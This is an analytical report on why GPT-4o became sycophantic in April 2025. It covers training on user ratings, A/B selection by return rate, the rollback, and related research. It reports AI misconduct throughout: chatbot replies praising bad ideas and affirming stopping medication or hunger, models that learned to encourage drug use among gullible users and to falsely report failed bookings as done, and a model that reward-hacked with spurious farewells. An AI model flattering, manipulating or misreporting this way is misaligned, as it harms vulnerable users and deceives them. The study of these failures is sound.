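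Memory and fresher data are harder to fit into this explanation, because neither is a reward. OpenAI says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Memory gives a model more of the user's beliefs to agree with. OpenAI doesn't say what the fresher data contained. If it included recent ChatGPT conversations, an experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests how it could have contributed. They trained a chatbot for 120 steps, removing all emojis from answers before scoring them so that the reward model couldn't favour emojis. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. A model could pick up a habit of praise in the same way, but it is a guess that GPT-4o did.

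OpenAI published its explanation a week after the release and called it an "early assessment". It wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and its list of changes ends with "among others". OpenAI didn't disclose in the post how it weighted the rewards, how much user feedback it used or what the primary reward measured. It also reported no ablations, which are experiments in which engineers retrain a model with one change left out to see whether the fault disappears. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

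The claim that each change looked beneficial is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. Any one of the changes could have made GPT-4o more flattering by itself without anyone measuring it. Blaming the combination of changes also suits the company, because then no single decision is at fault. But OpenAI volunteered that its users' ratings had probably contributed, and it had no obvious reason to invent that.

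### Millions of side-by-side choices

Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a couple of years, had apparently not used them as a training signal before. According to the Wall Street Journal, however, the company was already training GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers.

The most detailed account is *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Journal article reprinted by the Indian newspaper Mint. According to a passage quoted on the blog ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their preferences into a training signal. People involved in the training told the reporters that OpenAI called this LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". A later Journal article, republished by the Greek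 newspaper To Vima in February 2026, describes the same method, in which researchers showed people slightly different answers to their queries and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o.

Even at a million comparisons a day, users would produce more than 450 times the 15,000 pairs that Sharma and colleagues examined within a week. User comparisons also cost much less than paid experts' judgements, and they come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues make this argument for user feedback in general. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, and their preferences may differ from those of ordinary users.

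One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the effect on internal dashboards of daily active users was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump." The phrase "statistically significant" suggests a controlled comparison, but the article includes no figures or confirmation that there was one. According to the article in To Vima, people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in daily users in both 2024 and 2025. ChatGPT was also growing for other reasons, so the size of LUPO's contribution is unknown.

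Prerelease versions that engineers had trained heavily on user signals did not improve appreciably on internal evaluations of subjects such as science and reasoning, according to the passage on ziyunli. If that is right, people used ChatGPT more even though it had not become measurably better at difficult questions. Some of the appeal may have been legitimate, since a clearer explanation or a better layout is a real improvement that a science test doesn't measure. But flattery would also increase use without raising test scores.

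Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The Journal reports that engineers kept relying on them in later updates because the model was so popular with users. This is the most direct evidence that popularity influenced how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, as well as which version it released, but it comes from people the newspaper doesn't name.

It also complicates OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy in April. Side-by-side choices can favour flattery just as thumbs ratings can, and OpenAI doesn't mention training on them in its post. The Journal writes that GPT-4o remained sycophantic after OpenAI went back to the March version, which lacked the new combination of changes. The thumbs reward may therefore have worsened a tendency that earlier training on users' choices had helped to create.

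### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues published the weights and results that are missing for GPT-4o. They chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts correlated with return visits. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Each extra 10 percentage points was associated with 8% higher odds, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, but they show how a return rate can influence training without serving as a reward, because the company looks for the click that best predicts return visits and trains on it.

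The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. They tested each version on randomly assigned Meta AI users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
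| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280 with the heaviest weight. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. The researchers write in their introduction that they achieved gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that gained 28% lost 16% on helpfulness. The version with the smaller weight fits that description better.

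Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people liked to end a chat with one. The version with the heaviest weight began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, and in one case it answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

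The reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But hearts were a poor measure of a good answer. The goodbyes also show that approval and engagement can diverge, since a chatbot that keeps ending conversations gets hearts but users spend less time with it. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

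Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the AI characters, set out to increase engagement and used trained annotators' judgements as their main reward. They also tried predicted thumbs-ups but decided these were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, partly because thumbs ratings at the end of conversations reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They kept the predictions only to help rank candidate answers from which to build training examples.

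Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both the share of days on which people used the characters and the amount they used them. The exception, version 12, was optimised too hard. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure, but another trained on conversations with staff and contractors did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The team then decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%.

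This safeguard could miss a problem like GPT-4o's, because Meta set the threshold by looking at which versions had succeeded or failed with users. It recognised version 12 as a failure largely because people used it less. If a flattering model makes people use it more, as the Journal reports GPT-4o did, a company that checks its rewards against engagement will conclude that the rewards are working.

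### Learning whom to flatter

A model can also learn to treat users differently. Six months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one scenario, the user wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use. In another, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Others involved political opinions and requests for advice about a harmful choice.

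Before training, the model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through, because the simulated users rewarded it. The researchers then changed the drug-use scenario so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their drug use and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

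The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate users in subtler ways.

These experiments show what a model can learn when it is trained almost entirely on user approval. OpenAI used several rewards, and the primary one was supposed to prevent this behavior. The simulated users were also cruder than real people, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario about harmful choices was unrealistic. Still, a small minority of users who reward bad advice is enough for the problem to arise, and a product with hundreds of millions of users will have one.

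Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested whether the targeting depends on the model's ability to tell users apart. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to make simulated users feel better when they talked about their problems. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied this share from none to half. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

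When the model couldn't see what users wanted, it became more lenient with everyone. The original model told posters who were in the wrong that they were not at fault 34% of the time. That rate rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of users who wanted reassurance during training, and barely changed when there were no such users. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. The rate rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points).

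When the researchers gave the model each user's wish during training, it behaved much as Williams and colleagues had found. It sided at least 96% of the time with users who wanted reassurance, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault.

Few people tell ChatGPT that they want reassurance more than the truth, so training on its users' ratings probably resembles the version of the experiment in which users' wishes were hidden from the model. Memory could bring it closer to the version in which the model knew those wishes, since months of past conversations may show what a user likes to hear. If these results carry over, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would make ChatGPT more flattering to everyone, and memory would lead it to flatter most the users who most wanted it. This extrapolates a long way from one small model and simulated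 users, but it would help explain why OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but not generally.

Neither change was easy to detect. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored little worse than the original, and sometimes better, on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained stayed within about 4 points of the original on a standard sycophancy test, but on the Reddit posts they were 6 to 25 points more likely than the original to side with someone in the wrong.

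## How A/B tests and return rates decided which version was released

In April 2025 OpenAI had many versions of GPT-4o and could release only one. Users' ratings and habits would have affected this choice even if OpenAI had never trained on ratings. If a company chooses between two versions by how often people return to each, it will release the more flattering one whenever flattery brings people back.

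### Two accounts of the choice

HH stood out among the handful of versions that reached the A/B tests. OpenAI published its account of what followed on 2 May 2025, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries published the employees' account nearly seven months later.

| | OpenAI's post | Employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| What the A/B test measured | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns (the usual list for any A/B test) | Preference between answers, and daily return |
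| Result | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily (four employees) |
| Hands-on check | Some testers said the model felt slightly off | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off (one member of the team) |
| Sycophancy | Staff had discussed the risk "for a while", but testers did not explicitly flag it | The team created a Slack channel to discuss it (three employees) |
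| Reason for release | "Positive signals" from users | Performance metrics outweighed the hands-on check |

In each account, staff had doubts about the model and OpenAI released it because of how users had responded. OpenAI's post doesn't mention daily return, though "usage patterns" could easily include it, and the company confirmed that August that it pays attention to whether people return daily. The claim that HH raised daily return comes only from the four employees. Four sources are good support for a newspaper report, but they may all have seen the same dashboard or heard about it from the same colleague.

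Neither account gives the size of the rise, the length of the trial or the weight OpenAI gave daily return relative to the other measures. Neither shows that OpenAI used the return rate as a training reward. A model trained only on ratings could still bring people back more often, because people tend to return to a chatbot whose answers they like.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. But a Slack channel about sycophancy suggests that staff had already identified the problem by name. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before the release but don't date it. Both accounts could be accurate if testers formally reported only that HH felt off while colleagues discussed flattery elsewhere. In that case, OpenAI's wording is true but suggests that staff had noticed less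 than they had.

### Why the hands-on check lost

The Model Behavior team objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in validating users. Over the years, the team had helped change ChatGPT's voice from that of a "prudent robot" to that of a warm friend, which makes its objection more persuasive than one from people who had always wanted a drier product.

According to OpenAI, the evaluations and A/B tests were positive, and it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

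In the same post, OpenAI says hands-on checks are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations or A/B tests might miss. A problem that an A/B test misses will always come with good A/B results, so those results were a poor reason to discount the testers. If OpenAI followed the A/B test every time the two disagreed, the hands-on check could stop only models that would have failed the A/B test anyway.

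OpenAI also had options beyond those in its question. It could have released another finalist, or kept GG, which was only about four weeks old, while it investigated what was wrong with HH. The company expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it did not plan to announce it in advance. Users would have lost little by waiting another two weeks for it.

### The missing test for sycophancy

OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, so nobody could check the testers' impression against such a measurement. The problem was already known. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its own Model Spec. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests but had not finished them.

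OpenAI could also have used an existing test for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials from American regulators and the Justice Department, points to two public sets of test questions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on the Financial Times podcast FT Tech Tonic that the company had built tools to detect when a model validates users too much or tells them they are unique. "As far as I can tell," he said, OpenAI had not put them into practice. Adler no longer worked there when he said this, but the automatic classifiers in OpenAI's studies with MIT show that the company had the expertise to build a test for flattery.

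Such a test would have needed few resources, and no user would have had to try either model. Suppose engineers gave GG and HH the same 1,000 prompts, each describing a weak idea or a bad decision, and GG praised 20% of them while HH praised 30%. The standard error, the typical size of a difference produced by chance alone, would be about 1.9 percentage points, and the 10-point gap would be more than five times as large.

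An existing sycophancy test might still have missed the problem. Williams et al. and Zhang et al. each trained models that behaved much worse with certain users but scored about as well as before on standard sycophancy tests. Those tests often check whether a model abandons a correct fact when the user disagrees, so a model can pass them and still praise every business plan it is shown.

A company must also be willing to block a release over a poor test result. In spring 2025 OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It might well have treated a sycophancy score the same way, weighing a poor score and the testers' doubts against the users' approval.

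### What an A/B test can detect

OpenAI hasn't published the results of the HH trial, but an invented one shows what such a trial can and can't reveal. Suppose 100,000 users get the new version and 100,000 keep the old one, and that daily return is 40% with the old version and 41% with the new:

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022

The rise of 0.01 is about four and a half standard errors. If the two versions were equally good at bringing people back, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 trials. The company can be confident that the new version brings about 1,000 more people back each day.

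The return rate doesn't show why users come back. It is the same whether 1,000 users all return for better help with mathematics, or 600 return for the mathematics and 400 for the praise. Individual users can't tell the company much about this either, because someone who reads that their idea is brilliant can't know that the model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

Suppose the new version also doubles the number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania, from 70 to 140. The standard error of the difference between the two counts is roughly the square root of their sum, or about 14.5, so the increase of 70 is 4.8 standard errors. The trial would show this harm about as clearly as it shows the rise in daily return, but only if someone counted the cases. The same 70 people would change the return rate by at most a third of a standard error.

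But accurate counting is difficult. Suppose that only 10 of the 70 people are real cases and 60 are false alarms, the same proportion as in the earlier example about OpenAI's weekly estimates. If the new version doubled the real cases to 20, the count would rise from 70 to 80. That is a difference of only 0.8 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. To reach three standard errors, the company would need about 1.35 million users in each group. OpenAI had enough users for that, but a trial that large would have exposed many more people to a possibly harmful model. For rare harms, a better detector or a test on simulated conversations is safer than a larger trial.

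OpenAI could not have made even the crude count that spring, because it was not yet searching conversations for such signs. Six months after HH, it published a five-step plan for reducing such harms. The first two steps are to define the problem and begin to measure it, according to a follow-up brief by Georgetown Law (2025).

An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions. OpenAI compared HH with GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged after the release that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Even a perfect measure of flattery would therefore have understated how flattering HH was, unless OpenAI had also compared it with an older version or a fixed standard. If a company compares each new model only with the previous one, it can approve a series of small changes that it would have rejected as a single large change.

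### Choosing versions as a slow form of training

If OpenAI releases an update only when it raises the return rate, and builds each update on the last one released, the process resembles reinforcement learning with the return rate as the reward. Over enough rounds, ChatGPT would acquire whatever traits bring people back, even if no engineer ever put the return rate in a reward signal.

The comparison is sound, but selection of this kind conveys little information. Choosing one of five candidates conveys at most about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so if each had five candidates, the choices conveyed fewer than 12 bits in total. A user's choice between two answers conveys up to one bit, and ChatGPT asked for such choices millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal. The model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to recognise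 gullible users from their background, which is too intricate to learn from 12 bits.

But it takes little information to make a model somewhat more flattering in general. The expected change in one round of selection is approximately:

change in flattery = ρ × k × s

Here s is the standard deviation of flattery among the candidates, or how much they typically differ, and ρ is the correlation between flattery and return rate. The number k depends on how many candidates compete and is about 1.16 for the best of five. If ρ is 0.3, one round raises flattery by about 0.35 standard deviations. Five rounds raise it by about 1.7 if each round starts from the last winner and the new candidates vary as much as the old ones. That would noticeably change the model's personality within a year without anyone having chosen the change.

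OpenAI's process meets the first condition only loosely. Each update involves new post-training, so a new version doesn't automatically inherit the behavior of the last version that won. But engineers remember what worked, so one version's success with users can still affect the next. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers kept using signals from users because GPT-4o was popular.

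The value of ρ is unknown outside OpenAI, and it could be small. People also return for faster answers, better code and a chatbot that remembers their projects, and a candidate that does these things better may beat a more flattering one. Cheng and colleagues found that people had a greater wish to return after agreeable replies, which suggests that ρ is above zero. OpenAI could also have cancelled the effect by removing the most flattering candidates before the A/B test, as it already did with those that scored poorly on safety, but it would have needed a test for flattery to do so.

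Selection also can't produce a trait that none of the candidates has. HH learned to flatter during training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs ratings. It then beat the other finalists and GG in the A/B test. The test did harm if it led OpenAI to choose HH over a finalist that was equally capable and flattered less. If all the finalists were trained in similar ways and flattered about equally, the test only failed to stop a fault that training had caused. No published account describes the other finalists, so how much of the blame belongs to selection is unknown.

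Selection would matter more if OpenAI ran trials more often. Weekly trials would give ten times as many rounds as GPT-4o had in its first year. Adding candidates would have less effect, since going from five to a hundred raises k only from 1.16 to about 2.5. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. Most A/B tests compare buttons, prices or menus, but a company can just as easily test a change to the system prompt, which can alter a chatbot's personality without retraining.

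### The dispute over the motive

OpenAI attributes the release to misreading the evidence. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the longer post, it says users' feedback is critical to its decisions but that it is responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

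Georgetown Law's brief blames commercial incentives and haste. AI companies want to make products that people enjoy, and flattery is one way to do that. According to the brief, OpenAI was also becoming less cautious. It dissolved a team working on long-term safety in May 2024, and nearly half of its researchers on the safety of highly capable AI reportedly left in the following months. In February and April 2025, it launched two products before publishing their safety reports. On 10 April, two weeks before HH, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

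This history makes it plausible that OpenAI rushed the update, but little of it concerns ChatGPT's personality. Several more weeks of testing for malicious use would probably not have revealed that HH flattered users. The brief's best evidence is OpenAI's admission that it launched the model despite testers' doubts. The brief also lists open questions: who approved the update, which metrics OpenAI used and what score a model needed for release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries have since reported that Turley oversaw the update, but not who made the final decision.

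Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the well-known allegation that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into one week for the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The two releases are easy to confuse because the complaint's preceding paragraph quotes what OpenAI wrote about the April 2025 update, but a rushed launch in 2024 would not prove that OpenAI rushed HH.

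Some critics believe that OpenAI wanted the flattery. A post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that by late 2025 OpenAI had all the users it needed and next had to keep them. It quotes a commentator's hypothesis that the company had spent months making ChatGPT more like the companion chatbots of Character.AI, which held young users' attention far longer. This is an inference from how ChatGPT behaved and what OpenAI stood to gain. It fits poorly with what happened in April, when OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy and the company withdrew the update within days.

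Adler suggests a less deliberate connection. In a TechCrunch interview, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *How AI chatbots keep you chatting*, he said that AI companies have an incentive to increase use, so if users like sycophancy, this "indirectly gives them an incentive for it". He added that things people enjoy in small doses often lead to larger changes in behaviour that they don't like. On this view, OpenAI could have produced a flattering model without intending to, by trying to make it popular and treating popularity as a sign of quality.

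Adler's explanation fits the evidence best, and under it OpenAI's and Georgetown's readings differ less than they first appear to. The A/B results probably reflected real preferences, because a trial with enough users measures very precisely what people like. OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as a measure of what was good for users. Commercial pressure made the mistake more likely by influencing what the company had learned to measure. OpenAI had been tracking use since early 2023 but had not finished its tests for sycophancy, so when the two kinds of evidence conflicted, it had only a feeling that something was off to weigh against the numbers.

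On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately, using many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states present some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. A flattering model alone can't prove these allegations, because an honest mistake in reading an A/B test would have produced the same model.

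Internal records could help decide between the two explanations. In June 2026 New York's attorney general, acting on behalf of 42 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) lists user retention among the subjects. The most useful document would be the comparison of finalists that OpenAI's managers saw before they chose HH. If a less flattering version had matched HH on users' ratings and lost only on daily return, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. If HH led on every measure OpenAI had, the company's account of an honest misreading would be easier to believe.

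## The April 2025 update and its rollback

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to HH on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Altman wrote on X, "We updated GPT-4o today!" and said the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI also mentioned changes to memory, better results in science and mathematics, and conversations that would lead more actively to "productive results".

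Users complained at once. By Saturday Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (glazing is slang for lavish praise) and promised a fix. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that HH was not behaving as expected. That night Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said parts of it were very good. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night.

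On Monday 28 April the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he remembers thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." OpenAI started restoring the earlier model that day and took about 24 hours to finish, so that the service would stay stable. On Tuesday Altman announced that the update was "100% rolled back" for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*).

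OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but thought it remarkable that the company had posted anything about a fault in a chatbot's personality. He much preferred the longer post of 2 May, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem". In it, OpenAI promised to let personality problems block a release even when A/B results looked good, and to announce even subtle updates. The company also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

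### What HH wrote to people

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another, on Reddit, proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the plan "genius" and, according to the title of the post, advised investing $30,000 in it. Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English. ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145 and wrote that comparing Whiton with most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". When someone complained about the flattery, ChatGPT answered that noticing it meant "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most".

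The same habit was dangerous when the message described an illness. VentureBeat (2025) quotes a prompt from an account called AISafetyMemes, written as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing relatives were responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT answered "good for you" and "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". The quoted reply doesn't question the radio signals or suggest seeing a doctor. In another exchange, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT's response included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

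These examples reached the public mainly through users' posts and screenshots. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits the eating-disorder exchange to Bloomberg but doesn't say whether a reporter reproduced it. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) says only that ChatGPT "appeared to" say it was proud of someone for coming off medication in a similar Reddit screenshot. This caution is appropriate because a screenshot can leave out earlier messages or the user's standing instructions, either of which can change an answer.

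OpenAI did confirm the general pattern, writing that HH had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The screenshots can't establish how often this happened, because people wrote many of the prompts as traps and shared the most striking results. A secondhand account on Reddit may be closer to ordinary use, since the person involved wasn't trying to trick the chatbot. The poster said a friend had often asked ChatGPT about relationship trouble and got fairly good advice, but now it agreed with every negative thought and told the friend to break up.

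After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart tested ChatGPT by asking whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT allowed for a metaphorical sense but wrote that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". A few days earlier, according to a screenshot that Nolan quotes, it had told someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". The newer answer is clearly better, but the comparison isn't fair because the earlier user had stated a belief for ChatGPT to agree with, while Stewart asked a question. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently the next time.

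### What a new system prompt could repair

On Monday the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message, or system prompt, that "had unintended behavior effects", and had now found "an antidote". This suggested that the prompt had caused the trouble. OpenAI did not publish the original or the revised prompt, so Willison asked whether anyone had extracted them. A user called elder_plinius, known for getting chatbots to break their rules, had both.

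The old prompt instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In Willison's comparison, published on 29 April, the replacement reads: "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." It also includes an instruction to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

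OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and other people had noticed that it was in the prompt long before HH. Willison had at first assumed that the line was to blame, since matching someone's mood sounds likely to lead to flattery, but he later added a correction. The new wording was a temporary workaround until the earlier model was back.

Changing the system prompt is quick because it doesn't alter the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that HH had new weights as well as a new prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, a company can't undo that just by switching something off.

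Suppose HH flattered 80% of people who brought it a bad idea and an older version flattered 50%. If the same new instruction cut the odds of flattery (the ratio of flattering to non-flattering replies) to a fifth in both models, HH would still flatter 44% of those people and the older model only 17%. HH with the instruction would therefore flatter people nearly as often as the older model without it. One user also complained that HH ignored custom instructions, the standing requests that users can write. If that was common, HH may have been unusually hard to correct with written instructions.

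The new instruction also covered only ChatGPT, because developers who build products on OpenAI's models write their own system prompts. To remove the sycophancy from the model itself, OpenAI had to replace the weights, either by training a new model or by going back to an old one.

### The version OpenAI went back to

The old model was GG, which OpenAI had released on 27 March and described as "intuitive, creative, and collaborative", according to eWeek. GG was flattering too. On 21 April, three days before anyone outside the trial had HH, the website Creative Collaboration ran an article headlined *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone*. Briefly's summary dates the complaints to late March. When Altman criticised "the last couple of" updates, he was therefore criticising the model OpenAI was about to restore.

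The problem may have begun before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Since GG appeared only at the end of the month, some of the senders had probably been talking to an earlier version. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* likewise describes a steady trend towards sycophancy in GPT-4o, which the April update amplified and brought to wider attention.

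OpenAI kept GG because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The company couldn't combine those skills with an older version's manners without training another model, because both depend on the same weights. Restoring an older version would therefore have made ChatGPT worse at those tasks. Nothing in the reporting suggests that user return rates decided the matter. But OpenAI knew that GG flattered people when it made the model the default again for hundreds of millions of them. Its two posts described the restored model only as "more balanced", which was true in comparison with HH but would have led a reader who had missed Altman's remark to think the problem was over.

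Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it was one from November 2024, which would mean OpenAI also removed the March changes. There is better support for the March version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed OpenAI employees, give that account, and the company wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version", which was the one from March.

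Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, soon tested whether the rollback had worked. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, posted as sjadler (2025), he asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them before the release. He called the results "extremely weird" in the post's full title, listed in the writer Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave".

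Adler later examined one long conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Brooks. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that Adler ran some of the automatic classifiers from OpenAI's work with MIT on 200 of the messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. The conversation had already gone badly wrong, so these percentages don't measure how ChatGPT behaves with a typical user, but they show that OpenAI's own tools could detect the behaviour.

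The most systematic test came after the launch of GPT-5. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had another language model, Kimi K2, play a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. They wrote 14 opening messages and ran each conversation for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand to see what the public sees, and the team repeated the conversations through the developer interface. Two people then graded every answer for four bad behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four good ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help.

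In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per answer as GPT-5. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o's score was nearly double its score in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help only a fortieth as often. This gap is consistent with ChatGPT's system prompt and other safeguards restraining a model that still tended to flatter, although the researchers couldn't see which layer made the difference. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o suggested outside help most often at the fourth turn, then less often as the simulated user became more deeply involved.

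These results are good evidence that GPT-4o remained sycophantic long after April, but they don't measure how much the rollback achieved. The researchers had no access to HH for comparison, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in the meantime. When the researchers tested one model through the developer interface twice, two months apart, its behaviour reversed. The graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores, though the main findings held for each grader.

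### Why vocal users hated what the testers had liked

The trial and the outcry may both have been accurate, because OpenAI chose its testers at random, while the complaints on X and Reddit came from people who chose to post. If, for example, 60% of users mildly preferred HH, 39% didn't care and 1% hated it, HH would easily win a trial of 100,000 people, with 60,000 in favour and 1,000 against. But 1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week would be 5 million, enough to produce a weekend of online ridicule. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. Nobody has published a survey of what other users thought.

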